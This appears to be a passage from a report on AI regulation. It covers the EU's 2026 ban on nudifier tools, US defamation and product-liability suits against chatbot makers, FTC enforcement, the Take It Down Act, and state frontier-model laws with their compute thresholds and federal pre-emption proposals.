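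The Act already contained broad prohibitions on AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques and on AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation, but neither fits nudifiers well. Both require the system to distort somebody's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A nudifier does not manipulate its user, because it does what he asks. It harms the woman in the photograph, who may never have used the system and whose behaviour it does not change. One could argue that the picture deceives the people who see it, but the prohibition on manipulation requires that they be led into a harmful decision, and the picture humiliates the woman even if they make no such decision.

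The Act's other rules did not fit nudifiers either. The high-risk list did not include them. The duty to label deepfakes is meant to prevent deception, but a label does little for someone whose classmates are sharing the image. In 2021 the drafters had pictured AI as something that misleads people or makes decisions about them, which is a good example of Kaminski's imagined regulatory scene.

Other laws already covered part of the gap in the AI Act. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only those made public. Data-protection law also applies, and the Italian regulator used it in October 2025 to block the app Clothoff. The new ban applies to the companies that supply the tools, so enforcement need not wait for a victim to discover an image. The European Union justified the ban partly by the need for an explicit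 prohibition to make companies' duties clear.

The ban's wording is disputed. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful wording to avoid unintended consequences (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). EDRi thinks the concepts of intimacy and sexual content are too broad, and fears that companies will filter out lawful material, including sexual health information and the work of consenting adults. The preamble addresses some of this concern by excluding cartoons, medical images and virtual fitting rooms that reveal no intimate parts, and by accepting safeguards that match the state of the art. A cautious company may still block more than it has to, because refusing a lawful request costs less than defending a borderline one.

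EDRi also complains that legislators bypassed the Act's yearly review of prohibited practices. That review would have allowed proper consultation, but it can only produce a proposal, which Parliament and the Council would still have had to pass. By using a bill already under way, legislators finished within about four months of the Council's first draft. In the United States, the attempt to attach other measures to the popular email privacy bill helped defeat it. Bundling helped the nudifier ban, however, because the same bill included a delay that industry badly wanted.

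### Too broad, too specific, too slow

Critics who want less regulation say the Act covers too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments only bought time. The usual reply is that the broad definition of an AI system matters less than it seems, because the Act imposes duties only for systems that also fall under a prohibition, a high-risk category or a disclosure rule. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This reply addresses the objection to the definition better than the objection to the burden on systems that do qualify. Companies also still have to pay someone to determine whether their systems qualify.

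Others object that a law about AI is too specific because simpler software can do the same damage. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme spread people's yearly earnings evenly across the year to work out whether they had received too much in benefits. Because many had irregular incomes, the government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The calculation was an average, so a similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the AI Act. The best defence of the Act is that machine learning creates extra problems, such as unpredictable behaviour and decisions that nobody can explain, whereas anyone who sees a hand-written formula can check it. But Robodebt ran for years even though its formula was simple, which suggests that public decisions need safeguards whether or not they involve AI.

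In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues make a related criticism of laws that respond to one alarming use at a time, such as early bans on deepfakes. They argue that these laws treat symptoms and follow publicity more than the seriousness of the problem, and they recommend a general framework instead. The AI Act is the most ambitious such framework so far, but legislators had to add a ban on one alarming use just over two years after its adoption. A general framework apparently reduces the need for laws against individual uses without removing it, because the legislators who write it also have particular dangers in mind.

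The complaint about speed is the hardest to answer. The last high-risk rules will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed them, and the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Supporters can fairly reply that the functional definition needed no amendment to cover chatbots or AI agents, and that enforcing requirements without standards would have been unfair to companies that wanted to comply. EDRi answers that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources in time instead of reopening the law. Raposo wants lighter rules and EDRi stronger ones, but neither thinks the postponement solved the problem it was meant to address.

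## US laws on AI: general law, deepfakes and frontier models

The EU put most of its AI rules into one act, while the United States is trying three approaches. Courts and regulators apply general law to chatbots, Congress has passed a statute against one kind of harm, and several states regulate the technology itself.

### Chatbots and defamation

Dickinson expects ordinary law to deal with false statements by chatbots. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, tested this by suing OpenAI for defamation. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group, though the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

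The judge thought no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the accusation as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist soon found that the story was false and never published it. Walters also could not show that OpenAI had been careless, and he conceded that he had suffered no loss. Existing law therefore gave a clear answer, but his claim was too weak to show how that law would apply to a more serious case.

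Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim than Walters did. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because Google's AI summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If that is true, the summaries deceived readers and caused a financial loss, both of which were missing from Walters's case. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025 before a court decided the dispute.

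The requirement of fault may be the main obstacle in such cases. A public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is hard to prove when a chatbot invents an accusation, because nobody at the company has read it beforehand. Victims have a stronger case if the chatbot repeats the falsehood after they complain, because by then the company knows about it.

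### Chatbots as products

Families of people who died by suicide have relied mostly on product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product without proof of carelessness. But courts have been reluctant to apply it to words. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

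Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

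This distinction lets a court apply an old rule to a chatbot without making publishers liable for every harmful idea. It may be hard to maintain at trial, because a chatbot's design affects users largely through the words it produces. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested the distinction.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use. Courts have dealt with misuse in product liability cases for decades, and usually ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it. What caused the death is harder to decide, since the company could point to the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts.

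Legislators acted while these cases were still pending. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Another California law prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This second law is a modest repair to general law, because it leaves the other liability rules unchanged. In Congress, a 2025 bill called the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington research group, counts five major federal bills on chatbots.

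### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a deceptive company before anyone sues. It has had the most success against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in early 2025. Later that year the agency acted against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, when testing showed it was right only 53% of the time.

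These cases required no new legal theory, because a false claim about a chatbot is much like a false claim about another product. The agency went further with Rytr, whose software could write detailed customer reviews from very little information. In 2024 the FTC ordered the company to stop offering the feature, reasoning that it gave users the means to deceive. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. The statute's wording had not changed, so a company that relies on general law may also have to anticipate changes in the agency's leadership.

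In September 2025 the FTC used its power to study industries and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. Such a study can reveal a danger that no individual plaintiff could document, but it does not require a company to change its product.

### Fake intimate images

Existing law had a clearer gap when people used AI to make sexual images of someone without consent. By the early 2020s, nearly every state had a law against sharing private intimate images. Legislators had mostly been thinking of former partners who post real photographs, so many of these laws referred to the victim's own body or to an image the victim expected to stay private. A deepfake may put one woman's face on another woman's body, or on an invented one, without using any private photograph.

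In a Long Island case, Patrick Carey took pictures of former schoolmates from social media, altered them to look sexual and posted them on a pornographic website. When he was sentenced to six months in jail in 2023, the district attorney said that New York lacked adequate criminal laws against such deepfakes. Her office had relied on other offences, including stalking and a child sexual abuse charge. New York amended its law later that year. Some states had acted sooner, including Virginia, which in 2019 extended its law to cover falsely created images.

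Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, with two votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or forged. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image made through "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means" that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

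This definition mentions AI but also covers images edited by hand in Photoshop or made by methods not yet invented. The realism requirement is more likely to cause problems. It sensibly excludes cartoons, but a defendant might argue that a visible label or an obvious flaw makes a humiliating picture distinguishable from a real one.

The criminal offence took effect immediately. In April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under it. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, as well as to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which were already federal crimes. The case shows that prosecutors can use the Act, but not how much the Act adds to existing law when the conduct is this extreme. The Act should matter more when someone publishes a single fake of an adult and does not stalk or threaten her.

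The Act also requires online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The FTC enforces this duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026, too late to help the victims of the Grok images that prompted the EU's ban on nudifiers. Digital rights groups object that the removal rules lack some exceptions in the criminal offence, such as the one for matters of public concern. A platform with two days to decide may therefore delete lawful material.

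Unlike the EU's ban, the Act does not punish companies for supplying the tools. General law has filled part of that gap. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen popular nudifier websites under California's law against unfair business practices, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline.

### Colorado's act on high-risk AI

Colorado tried a broader law in 2024. Its act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Most users also had to assess each system's effects every year and tell people when the system had contributed to a decision against them.

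The drafters tried to reassure businesses by listing excluded technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers. But the exclusion did not apply if the technology was a substantial factor in an important decision, and a system that was not such a factor fell outside the definition anyway, so the list excluded almost nothing. A bank that scored its customers in a spreadsheet would still have had to work out whether the spreadsheet "infers" its outputs, which was part of the definition of AI.

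Colorado never applied the act in this form. The governor had signed it with reservations, and technology companies lobbied hard against it. In August 2025 legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments, and focuses on notifying people, giving them reasons for an unfavourable decision and letting them ask for human review. As with the EU's high-risk rules, the legislature passed a broad duty before discovering how hard it would be to put into practice.

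### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have regulated the most powerful general-purpose models, which their laws call frontier models. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks.

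New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it took effect. The legislature's version allowed fines of up to $30 million, which negotiations with the governor reduced to $3 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

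| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Computing used to train the model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
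| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

SB 53 defines a foundation model by function, as a model trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The computing threshold then separates frontier models from other foundation models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits.

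A court applying general law would not normally require a company to explain in advance how it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons. These statutes, like the EU's act, therefore respond more to a need for special rules than to a legal gap.

California also expected its definitions to become outdated, so from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether to update them and send recommendations to the legislature. The legislature does not have to adopt the recommendations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the RAISE Act instead gives an agency the power to make rules.

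### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate the computing needed to train a typical language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It needs about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore requires:

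6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36% of California's. To cross California's threshold, a developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. The example is close to Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters. SB 53 also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other significant changes to the model, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run.

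### Why the measure ages

The threshold of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the threshold. Like the EU's figure, it now covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. It can also miss capable models, because better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing.

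In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained two years earlier with 10^26, eight times as many.

A model's design also affects how much computation its training takes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Its performance was still competitive with that of models trained using far more operations.

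Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities without repeating most of its training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. That solves the problem for known distillation, but it puts another technique and another figure in the law that can become outdated.

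Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question. Since late 2024, developers have sold models that reason at length before replying, and they do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8 × 10^16 operations, a tiny fraction of its training compute. A user could run it a thousand times on one problem and get a much better result, but the model's legal status would not change.

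Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for such thresholds to work as governments have used them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend a more limited role for thresholds, as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Other evidence would then determine which precautions a developer must take. Their reasons are that computing tends to rise with capability, that an outsider can check how much a developer used, and that a threshold spares small companies because very large training runs are expensive.

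The state laws mostly use the threshold to select models for closer examination, since crossing it triggers disclosure duties rather than a ban. If a model is caught unnecessarily, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. The greater weakness is that a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined closely.

### Revenue and capability tests

Revenue is easier to measure than computing power, and it indicates which companies can afford to comply. A revenue threshold also spares universities and start-ups the heavier duties. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and have no revenue, while a large company's revenue may come mostly from advertising. A fixed sum also becomes outdated as an industry grows, as the two-cent royalty on piano rolls did.

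A capability test fits the purpose of these laws most closely. A statute could cover any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, however its developer trained it. But a developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies, and someone would have to decide which tests count. Results can also depend on how skilfully the testers prompt the model. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law would probably have to replace it even sooner than a computing threshold.

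SB 53 and its counterparts therefore combine the methods. They use computing and revenue to determine who must comply, but developers set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their own published frameworks. This keeps the details current without new legislation, but it gives the regulated companies much of the power to decide what counts as dangerous.

### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which they later shortened to five years as a compromise. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported a new attempt, which also failed. The next month President Trump ordered the Justice Department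 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order was much weaker than a statute because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would "federalize" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have enforced laws of general application and laws on how people use AI after its release.

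Under such a clause, a state law's survival would depend on whether it was drafted in neutral or specific terms. Georgia's defamation law and a product liability claim like Garcia's would survive, but a statute on frontier models would not. A state that wanted to keep its authority would have a new reason to avoid naming the technology. But the line between developing and using a model is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests its model before release.

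The sponsors narrowed the clause in July when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reporting. The summary names the three state laws as targets, so the word "new" does not exempt laws already in force. States could still regulate matters such as child protection and the use of AI.

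The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The figures for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting expenditure as well as revenue better indicates who is building advanced models, although a company with no sales still falls outside the higher tiers.

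A new official in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would help if the law came to cover too many ordinary models, but not if more efficient training let dangerous models fall below the thresholds. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a similar power, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

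Supporters of pre-emption want a single national standard because developers sell the same model everywhere, and complying with several slightly different laws costs money without obviously making anyone safer. This burden is still small because the three state laws are similar, but the argument will get stronger if more states write their own versions. Federal officials are also better placed to judge threats to national security. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

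Opponents fear that a federal law that does too little would replace existing state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported this complaint from a safety group in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had at least protected them from retaliation. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the earlier one.

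Opponents of pre-emption can also point to email privacy, where some states passed their own protections while Congress left the 180-day rule in place. If a federal AI law became as outdated and also barred the states from acting, only Congress could fix the part it covered. A three-year limit on pre-emption, as in the June draft, would reduce that risk.

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to set limits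 on AI quickly. They will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this requirement to favour light regulation. It could also result in no federal law, which would leave the three state laws in force.
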